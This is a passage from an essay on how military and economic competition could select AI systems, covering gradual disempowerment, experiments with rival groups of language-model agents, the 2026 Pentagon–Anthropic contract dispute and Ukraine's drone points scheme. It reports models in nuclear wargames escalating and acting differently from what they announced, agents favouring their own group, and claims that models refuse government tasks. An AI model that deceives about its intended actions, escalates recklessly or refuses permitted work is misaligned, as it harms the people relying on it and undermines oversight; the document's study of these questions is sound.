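Copies can also have opposed goals. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to try to stop its creators from starting a second copy with different goals, since that copy would be a rival. If two armies licensed the same model and each ordered its copy to defeat the other, war could not select between the models, because they would be identical. It could still favour one army's instructions, weapons or doctrine.

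This reasoning does not extend the copies' cooperation to people. A human soldier serving beside the machines is not a copy of them, so the formula gives no reason to expect them to make sacrifices for him. They would do so only if a designer or commander had made it part of their task.

### Rivalry between whole societies

A government that would prefer to keep machines out of its army might still feel forced to use them. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general theory of this pressure, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It holds that military and economic rivalry selects whole social systems, including their technology, regardless of what the people in them want. A society that refuses a useful weapon or machine may lose to one that accepts it, or may give in and copy it.

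Dafoe thinks that people who emphasise human choice and people who emphasise the force of technology can both be right, depending on the scale. A committee can reject a particular drone, but such decisions may matter much less over a century and across a whole continent, because the societies that made uncompetitive choices have changed course or lost power.

Military competition can push states to adopt technology even without conquest. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states mostly use technology invented abroad, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption because they fear attack or coercion. Such imitation probably matters more today than the elimination of states, since conquest has become rare.

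The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that forecasts of this sort give technology too much power. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he takes up the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new military technology to an open door, which people can choose whether to enter. The bans on chemical weapons support Roland up to a point, but they relied partly on fear of retaliation. A limit on what a drone's software may do would be harder to enforce, since a rival could remove it overnight without outsiders seeing the change.

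Dafoe's theory also leaves open how much it would matter if a state refused to automate a particular task. A rival that automates its supply depots may gain a great deal and force others to follow, but one that lets machines choose targets might gain nothing if the machines hit its own troops. Competition favours automating a task only if doing so brings an advantage, though fear can make governments copy practices that bring none.

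### States that no longer need soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what happens to citizens when states adopt AI under this pressure. It argues that states have served their people reasonably well mainly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people some control over their government, as voting does. The paper cites Tilly for the claim that the need helped make states more responsive, and argues that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

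Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders, and because they may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. Replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop an uprising before it grew.

Some governments that rely on oil revenue can ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could rely on taxes from AI companies in much the same way.

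The military participation ratio would fall close to zero in such a state, and by the earlier inequality, the ruler might then have less reason to grant rights. A ruler who would otherwise pay 500,000 soldiers 10 each, or 5 million in total, saves money by granting rights that cost 1 million instead. If machines replace nine-tenths of the soldiers, paying the remaining 50,000 costs 500,000. The ruler then does better to withhold the rights, as long as the machines cost less than another 500,000.

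That calculation concerns rights that a ruler has not yet granted, and taking away rights that people already have can be much harder. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men too young to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Costa Rica has remained a democracy since it abolished its army in 1948, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But all three countries still needed their people as workers, so they don't show what would happen if a state stopped needing its people for anything.

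Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between groups used to limit how harmful customs could become, because customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. This limit was loose, as Sparta's treatment of the helots shows, but a ruler who starved his farmers eventually had a weaker army. If machines grew the food and did the fighting, he could neglect people without losing strength, and might even gain some by spending the money he saved on more machines. Military competition would then favour states that treated their people worse.

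### People who still vote, own and command

Several critics doubt that people would lose power so completely. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. The question is fair for humanity as a whole, since nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or the First World War, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about bargaining. The French Republic needed soldiers in 1793 and promised men the vote, even though nobody controlled the course of the revolution.

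According to the essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, people would still own property after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them, though only a small fraction of people would have much. A commenter discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong adds that shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand, and asks whether the result would be human disempowerment or only a concentration of power. A concentration of power would be enough to break the bargain between rulers and soldiers. If a few thousand people owned the machines that worked and fought, a government would have to please them and could ignore everyone else.

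Citizens could vote against such a government. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. Voters would keep some power, because a parliament could still cut an army's budget or ban the automation of the police, provided the people who control the machines obey the law.

Generals and ministers would still be in command, at least at first. The danger is that they would need fewer people to agree with them. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to follow him or at least stay in their barracks, but with a robot army he might need only the passwords. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to buy machines that refuse some orders, such as an order to attack parliament. The kind of artificial conscience Hendrycks describes could make machines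 refuse such orders, although a commander during a war might see any refusal as a fault.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people who felt threatened would organise and might change society's course. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest and revolt, but they expect AI to make both less effective. Much depends on when people act, because strikes and mutinies would put far less pressure on a government that had already replaced its workers and soldiers than on one that still needed them.

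## Experiments with competing groups of AI agents

Hendrycks and his critics argue largely by analogy with animals, but researchers have also begun to put AI agents into rival groups and record what they do. The agents run on language models, and each one reads the rules and a record of earlier moves before writing its next move. One of these experiments is based on a recent theory of how cooperation evolved in people.

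### Why rivalry and repeated dealings may need each other

People often cooperate with someone they will never meet again. One explanation is that humans evolved in small groups, where people usually met new acquaintances again and so benefited from cooperating from the start. Another is competition between groups. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated both in *Super-additive cooperation* and found that neither reliably produces cooperation on its own.

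In the game, two players start with equal amounts. The first gives some to the second, who receives double that amount. The second then gives something back, which is also doubled. Suppose each starts with 10 and the first gives 4. If the second gives back 5, the first ends with 16 and the second with 13, but if the second gives back only 2, the first ends with 10 and the second with 16.

When members of a group play each other 100 times, generous players, who give back more than they received, spread at first. But once everyone gives nearly everything, it hardly matters how a player would respond to a small gift, so that part of the strategy drifts at random. Players who give back more than they received after a small gift, but less after a large one, can then spread. Finally, players who always give back less than they received displace them, and cooperation collapses.

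On its own, competition between groups supports cooperation only if few agents migrate, the richer group is very likely to win, and agents move before they play the game rather than afterwards. If they move afterwards, they carry their gains to another group just before the groups compete.

Cooperation spreads under a much wider range of conditions when repeated dealings are combined with competition between groups. Repeated dealings reward generosity, and competition removes groups in which cooperation has started to decline. Only 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies has to be between groups, which is close to the genetic differences in Bowles's data. The simulated people give little to outsiders and return less than they receive from them. Selection on this behaviour is weak because dealings with outsiders contribute little to anyone's success in the model.

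Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people from two groups in Papua New Guinea played the game once. Players who moved second returned more than they had received if their partner was from their own group, and less if their partner was from the other group. Only the combined model regularly predicts this, though people could also have learned to play this way during their lives. The simulations also weaken Bowles's argument, because they suggest the number of ancient war deaths matters less than which groups fought each other and who died.

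### Two teams of three

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether AI agents behave the same way. They used three small models, Qwen3, Phi4 and Cogito, and ran six copies of one model in each tournament. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who refuse get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that agent gets nothing and the other gets 5. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that their names would not influence the agents.

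In the first condition, all six agents played each other and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played teammates and opponents, and tried to raise both their personal and team scores. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model.

| Share of moves that were cooperative | Repeated dealings | Team competition | Both |
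|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third condition, as the theory predicts, and mainly with teammates. The gap in cooperation between teammates and opponents was widest for Phi4 and narrowest for Cogito. Cogito also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it cooperated out of habit without understanding the situation.

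The team score is a simpler explanation for the rise in cooperation than rivalry. Two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points for their team, compared with 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent told to raise the team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if no other team exists. In the second condition, agents had no teammates to play, so their lower cooperation is not a fair baseline. They also played each opponent for several rounds, whereas Efferson's competition-only model has no repeated interactions. A better test would give agents a team score with and without a rival team.

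Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more on the first move of a match in the third condition, when they did not yet know which team the other player was on. But two of the five possible partners were now teammates, so cooperation was more likely to be worthwhile.

### What agents copy from their own side

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a group's name from the effect of its behaviour. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested single decisions by three of Anthropic's Claude models and 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

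When agents could not keep any points for themselves, the group name alone made most of them favour their own side. Among the 12 OpenAI models that showed a large effect, the median gap between what insiders and outsiders received was about 6 points. The gap fell to about 2 points when agents could keep points. What they had seen in earlier rounds then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points to the gap in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers with their group's name.

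Chen then replaced the real record of earlier rounds with invented records. The table shows the points an insider received minus the points an outsider received.

| | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

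All 18 models favoured outsiders if their own group had done so. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the live rounds because it almost always split the points equally, but it was only following an equal pattern that it had started itself. Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own side. When an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

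These agents behaved like people who follow whatever norms their group has. Following group norms is also one possible explanation of how war survivors behave. If military agents did the same, a record of their own side mistreating prisoners could lead them to mistreat more prisoners.

Chen also tested Sumner's idea that an outside threat makes a group more loyal. In an invented continuation of the game, the other group excluded the agents, blamed them and took their points for five rounds. This made some models favour their own group more and others favour it less. When there was a neutral third group and agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave their own, every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra left, although the GPT-4.1 and Astra agents had all said they would stay. Most agents who left, whatever their model, joined the neutral group, so the attack often drove agents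 away from their group instead of making them defend it.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected some models. Rewriting it in plain prose removed the effect of earlier rounds on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen limits the strong form of the claim about earlier rounds to the nine stronger models, whose favouritism persisted under every wording.

### Moral types in a simulated wilderness

The agents in both of these experiments could lose points but not die. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues put eight agents in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers, where they could gather plants, hunt together, share, rob, fight and have children. Agents died if their health ran out or they grew too old. Each agent's instructions gave it one of four moral types, with two agents per type, and children inherited their parent's type unchanged. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents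 about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents about themselves.

| Runs in which the type survived to step 80 | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard world (8 runs) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden (4 runs) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

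Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. In the standard world, kin-focused agents did best, partly because they accepted help from universal agents and used the surplus for their own families. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as competitors.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others. The first conclusion fits the totals. The second rests mostly on the four runs in which agents' types were hidden, because reciprocal agents survived more often when there was less time to talk. Each type also had only two founders, so one failed hunt could decide whether it survived.

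This experiment does involve selection, but among individuals and families. No group conquers another, so the success of the universal agents does not mean that war would favour them. The researchers also wrote the moral types into the agents' instructions and included no mutation, so a new attitude to outsiders could not evolve.

### Winning and losing a nuclear crisis

In other simulations, the outsider is an enemy state. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two studies from 2024, which tested models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

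For his own study, Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. These models are newer than those in the 2024 studies but older than the newest ones Chen tested. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

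No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it was about to lose at a deadline. In games without a deadline, it was usually restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games, and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the attack into all-out war.

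Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it held most of the disputed territory a turn before the end and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won. Claude also escalated when it was losing, often further than it had announced, but never chose all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

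Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios may also have contributed, since in some of them a leader was told that the regime's survival was at stake. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of the scenarios. It also does not establish how the models would treat a defeated country, because most games ended once one side had won decisively.

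In these games, Claude argued that a declining great power could not accept losses, and Gemini invoked the "rationality of irrationality", an idea from Cold War strategy. Payne had thought in 2017 that machines might respond to conflict very differently from people, but the models probably learned these arguments from human texts. They may have learned more from theories of nuclear war than from leaders' actions, such as the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its missiles from Cuba in 1962.

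### Keeping the winners

Agents can also cooperate largely out of habit, whatever the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents that could pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. Four of the five models kept paying when the chance of disaster was zero, although this only made them poorer. If an agent cooperates under all conditions, its cooperation within a team is not evidence that rivalry caused it.

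Tonini and Galke, Chen and Payne changed the prompts or the situation but did not select agents by their success. Some other experiments do. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the better-scoring half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. But each new agent wrote its own strategy, so a model that tends to write kinder strategies each time could become more cooperative even without selection. The market study added a condition without selection to check this. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents through 100 generations of changing prompts and found that cooperation lasted, but the agents did not compete in groups.

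Population size can affect whether selection favours cooperation. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. With six agents, the model that contributed least spread most. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way would reach their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. With 30 agents, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

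In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selection between groups preserved some cooperation in groups of four in two of three games, but selfish strategies took over in groups of 64. This fits Choi and Bowles's finding that selection between groups works better when groups are small. An experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in which prompts evolved, may be the closest to a real test. According to Huynh and colleagues, agents became uncooperative when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups. That result does not show what happens to a group that loses.

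A real test would begin with many groups of agents that differed in their training or instructions. After each contest, the experimenters would copy the winning group's agents with small random errors and discard the losers. After many generations, they would put the survivors in new situations with an enemy that had surrendered and a bystander who could neither help nor retaliate. They would also run a comparison population in which chance decided which groups survived, to show how much of the change came from the copying errors. No published experiment appears to have done all of this.

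Efferson's model suggests that such a test could easily miss the effect. If the treatment of losers does not affect who wins, selection will barely act on it, and the agents may keep the habits they started with. The experimenters would therefore have to run separate versions in which mercy helped a group win, made no difference, or weakened it. If agents from the first version later spared prisoners only when others would find out, selection would have favoured the kind of calculation Diodotus made about Mytilene. If they also spared prisoners in secret, war would have favoured mercy that did not depend on being seen.

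## How armed forces choose among AI systems

Armed forces are already choosing among AI systems, and some of their criteria are public. The fullest record comes from the United States, where in 2026 the Pentagon excluded a supplier that had refused to allow two uses of its models.

### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That summer it made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

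Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin later found, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the department had not regarded these limits as a security risk and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

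In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to the department's three million staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

### What the Pentagon asks for

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), sets several criteria for buying and keeping AI systems.

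| Criterion | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Speed | Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release |
| Objectivity | Officials must write tests, within 90 days, for whether models answer truthfully and without "ideological 'tuning'" |
| Permission | Every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", starting within 180 days |
| Replaceability | Systems must have open designs, so that the department can swap one component for another |
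| Results | Funding must depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions |

Hegseth wants these expectations to become "AI fitness standards". The standards would help the department decide which systems to keep or drop, though he did not mean fitness in Darwin's sense.

The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

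Less inspection could allow systems that cut corners to spread. In the earlier example, such systems decline if inspectors catch 20% of them in each round, but spread if haste reduces that to 10%. However, the memorandum does not abolish testing, and Lin found that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

Usage is also an imperfect measure, because staff may prefer a system that is quick and agreeable to one that warns them about weak evidence. Measuring the effect on missions would help correct this, but only if officials can tell which successes and failures the system caused.

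### The case for each side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected on moral grounds as well, writing in February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

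The department held that the elected government decides which lawful uses to make of a weapon or tool. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the department planned them.

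A commander has reason to worry about a supplier's conditions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. He also testified that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but an officer in the middle of an operation could not wait for such an answer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

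The weak point in the department's argument is that "lawful" rules out little. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University points out that the requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously before deployment comes from an internal Pentagon directive, not a statute. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to uses the department may permit later by changing its own rules. Congress could settle the matter by law, which would answer the objection that a private company should not make such decisions.

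Neither side was arguing about surveillance of foreigners. Rosen notes that Anthropic's agreement did not prohibit mass surveillance of them, and neither did the one OpenAI later signed. Anthropic's limit on surveillance matched Sumner's distinction between the in-group and outsiders, although its limit on weapons would have protected foreigners too.

### Exclusion and replacement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic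 as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations under two laws on 3 March.

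The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In the email, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for only one more change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on surveillance.

Meanwhile, the department turned to OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause. According to Rosen, OpenAI also negotiated safeguards that reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict these safeguards are. If the reports are right, the department accepted limits similar to those it had rejected, but from a company that conceded the department's right to decide how to use the models.

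A supplier's bargaining power, like a soldier's, depends on how hard it is to replace. Anthropic had at least three large competitors, and Hegseth's demand for interchangeable components would make every supplier easier to replace. Even so, replacing Claude took time. Rosen cites reports that the department was relying on it extensively in the war with Iran. Officials may also want a supplier's best product even when they object to its conditions. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

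### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could review one of them. In March, Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

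| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk, under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

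Much of the difference in how armed forces choose among AI systems comes from the law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the court decided that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating its design, and that the law does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but based their decision on its actions.

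The department's account of the danger changed during the dispute. In a March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it could not reach models running on the department's systems, and the department dropped the claim. The department then argued that the company might secretly build limits into Claude before delivery and that testing might miss them, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

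Any supplier's model could have hidden limits. Lin noted that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that it did not trust Anthropic, and she found that it had based this distrust largely on the company's statements to the press. Katsas raised a more general worry at the hearing, saying that the model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had used much the same point to argue against putting Claude in charge of weapons.

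There are few strong examples of Claude refusing tasks. The one that government lawyers cited most often involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Still, the majority warned of something much worse, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

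Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the law do. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing limits it disliked. The National Law Review says the ruling could also apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

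On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

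### Points for hits in Ukraine

Ukraine gives its drone units more direct influence over what the army buys. Crews upload video of their strikes, and officials check it and award the unit points based on the target. The unit can spend these points on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1.

In autumn 2025 a Ukrainian unit earned 12 points for killing a soldier, 25 for killing a drone operator and 40 for destroying a tank. It earned 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier alive. Ukraine values prisoners because it can exchange them for its own people in Russian captivity.

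The tariff gives crews a strong reason to accept a surrender, since a capture earns 120 points and a kill earns 12. If a crew could either kill a soldier for certain or try to capture him, and would earn nothing if he got away, attempting the capture would earn more points on average whenever its chance of success was above 10%. But if Russia stopped exchanging prisoners, officials might lower the reward for captures, and a crew that cared only about points would then be less likely to spare soldiers.

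The scheme tests drones against a real enemy, unlike a peacetime demonstration. Manufacturers whose drones hit their targets get more orders, and successful units get more equipment, which helps them hit more targets. Some drones use software that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If these drones hit more targets, units will buy more of them, and automation will spread without anyone having to decide how much is acceptable.

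But crews earn points only for what officials can confirm on video. They earn nothing for correctly deciding not to fire, and Ukrainian soldiers have complained that some crews hit vehicles that were already out of action. A unit that chooses drones by how many points they score might therefore prefer software that attacks doubtful targets to software that doesn't.

### China and models anyone can download

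Less is publicly known about how China's armed forces choose AI. In some 2025 procurement notices, they asked for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the published notices cover only part of what they buy and rarely explain why a bidder won. Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators presented the Anthropic dispute as evidence that China's close ties between companies and the military are an advantage. This claim is about loyalty and does not show that the armed forces get better systems.

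A supplier's refusal matters much less if the buyer can download the model. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military assistant they had built on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to take the model back. A buyer with its own copy can also train away many of the model's built-in refusals, so an army that dislikes a supplier's conditions does not always need a more willing one.

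### What refusing costs a supplier

The American dispute shows that a large buyer can punish a supplier for refusing, much as Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeders would suggest. It is less clear which trait the Pentagon was selecting against. If the appeals court is right about the motive, the Pentagon was punishing the refusal to accept a contract term, and other suppliers have reason to drop similar limits. Lin's explanation is that it was punishing public criticism, in which case a supplier might keep such limits by negotiating quietly. Michael's email of 4 March and the reported terms of the OpenAI deal both fit Lin's explanation better.

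The pressure is also weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon is only one customer. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, but the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company that sells mostly to civilians can lose every military contract and still have the money to train its next model, but small weapons makers have less choice.

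Commanders want an AI system that works when they need it and follows their orders, and officials want to be able to defend its use in court. Some restraints help with this, so armed forces do not simply want the system with the fewest. A model that refused to fire on people who had surrendered would still satisfy an "any lawful use" clause, because killing them is illegal. But Hegseth's memorandum does not require such a model, so a supplier that spent money on one might gain no advantage when the department compared it with its rivals.

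One dispute in one country, which depended heavily on the people involved, does not establish a trend. Evidence of a trend would have to come from contracts signed over several years by different governments, with suppliers that began with restrictions either dropping them or losing military business to suppliers that had none. Most of these contracts are secret, so researchers may have to rely on suppliers' published usage policies, which can change without revealing what a particular army has agreed to.

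## Whether success in war is evidence of moral truth

A country can win a war without showing that its values are right, just as the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without showing that the company was wrong about autonomous weapons. But Bagehot thought that strength and goodness tend to go together. If they do, victory is some evidence of who was right.

Victory in war is stronger evidence for a moral belief the more often the side with the true belief wins. Suppose two countries fight over opposed moral beliefs that initially seem equally likely to be true. If the side with the true belief wins 60% of such wars, the winner's belief is 60% likely to be true. If the side with the same belief wins three separate wars, the probability rises to 77%. But if sides with true and false beliefs win equally often, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many wars one side wins.

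### The debunking argument

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with natural selection in general, usually to challenge moral realism. *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau 2012) defines realism as the view that sincere moral judgements express beliefs, that some of these beliefs are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Antirealists about value think that what is valuable depends in some way on what people value.

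The best-known debunking arguments come from two works, Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, and Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people judge to be right and wrong.
2. It favoured judgements that helped people survive and have children, whether or not those judgements were true.
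3. If moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, most of our moral judgements could therefore be true only by a remarkable coincidence.
4. People who learn that a belief came from a process unconnected with its truth should stop trusting it, unless they have other evidence.
5. So if realism is correct, we have little reason to trust our moral judgements.

Joyce supports premise 4 with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that they believe this only because of the pill should begin to doubt it, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified unless someone finds independent support for them. Street thinks it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, so she rejects realism instead.

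Her dilemma gives realists two options. The first is to say that natural selection has nothing to do with moral truth, but then trusting our evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She thinks reflection cannot correct these judgements, because people can test them only against other moral judgements, which have the same origin.

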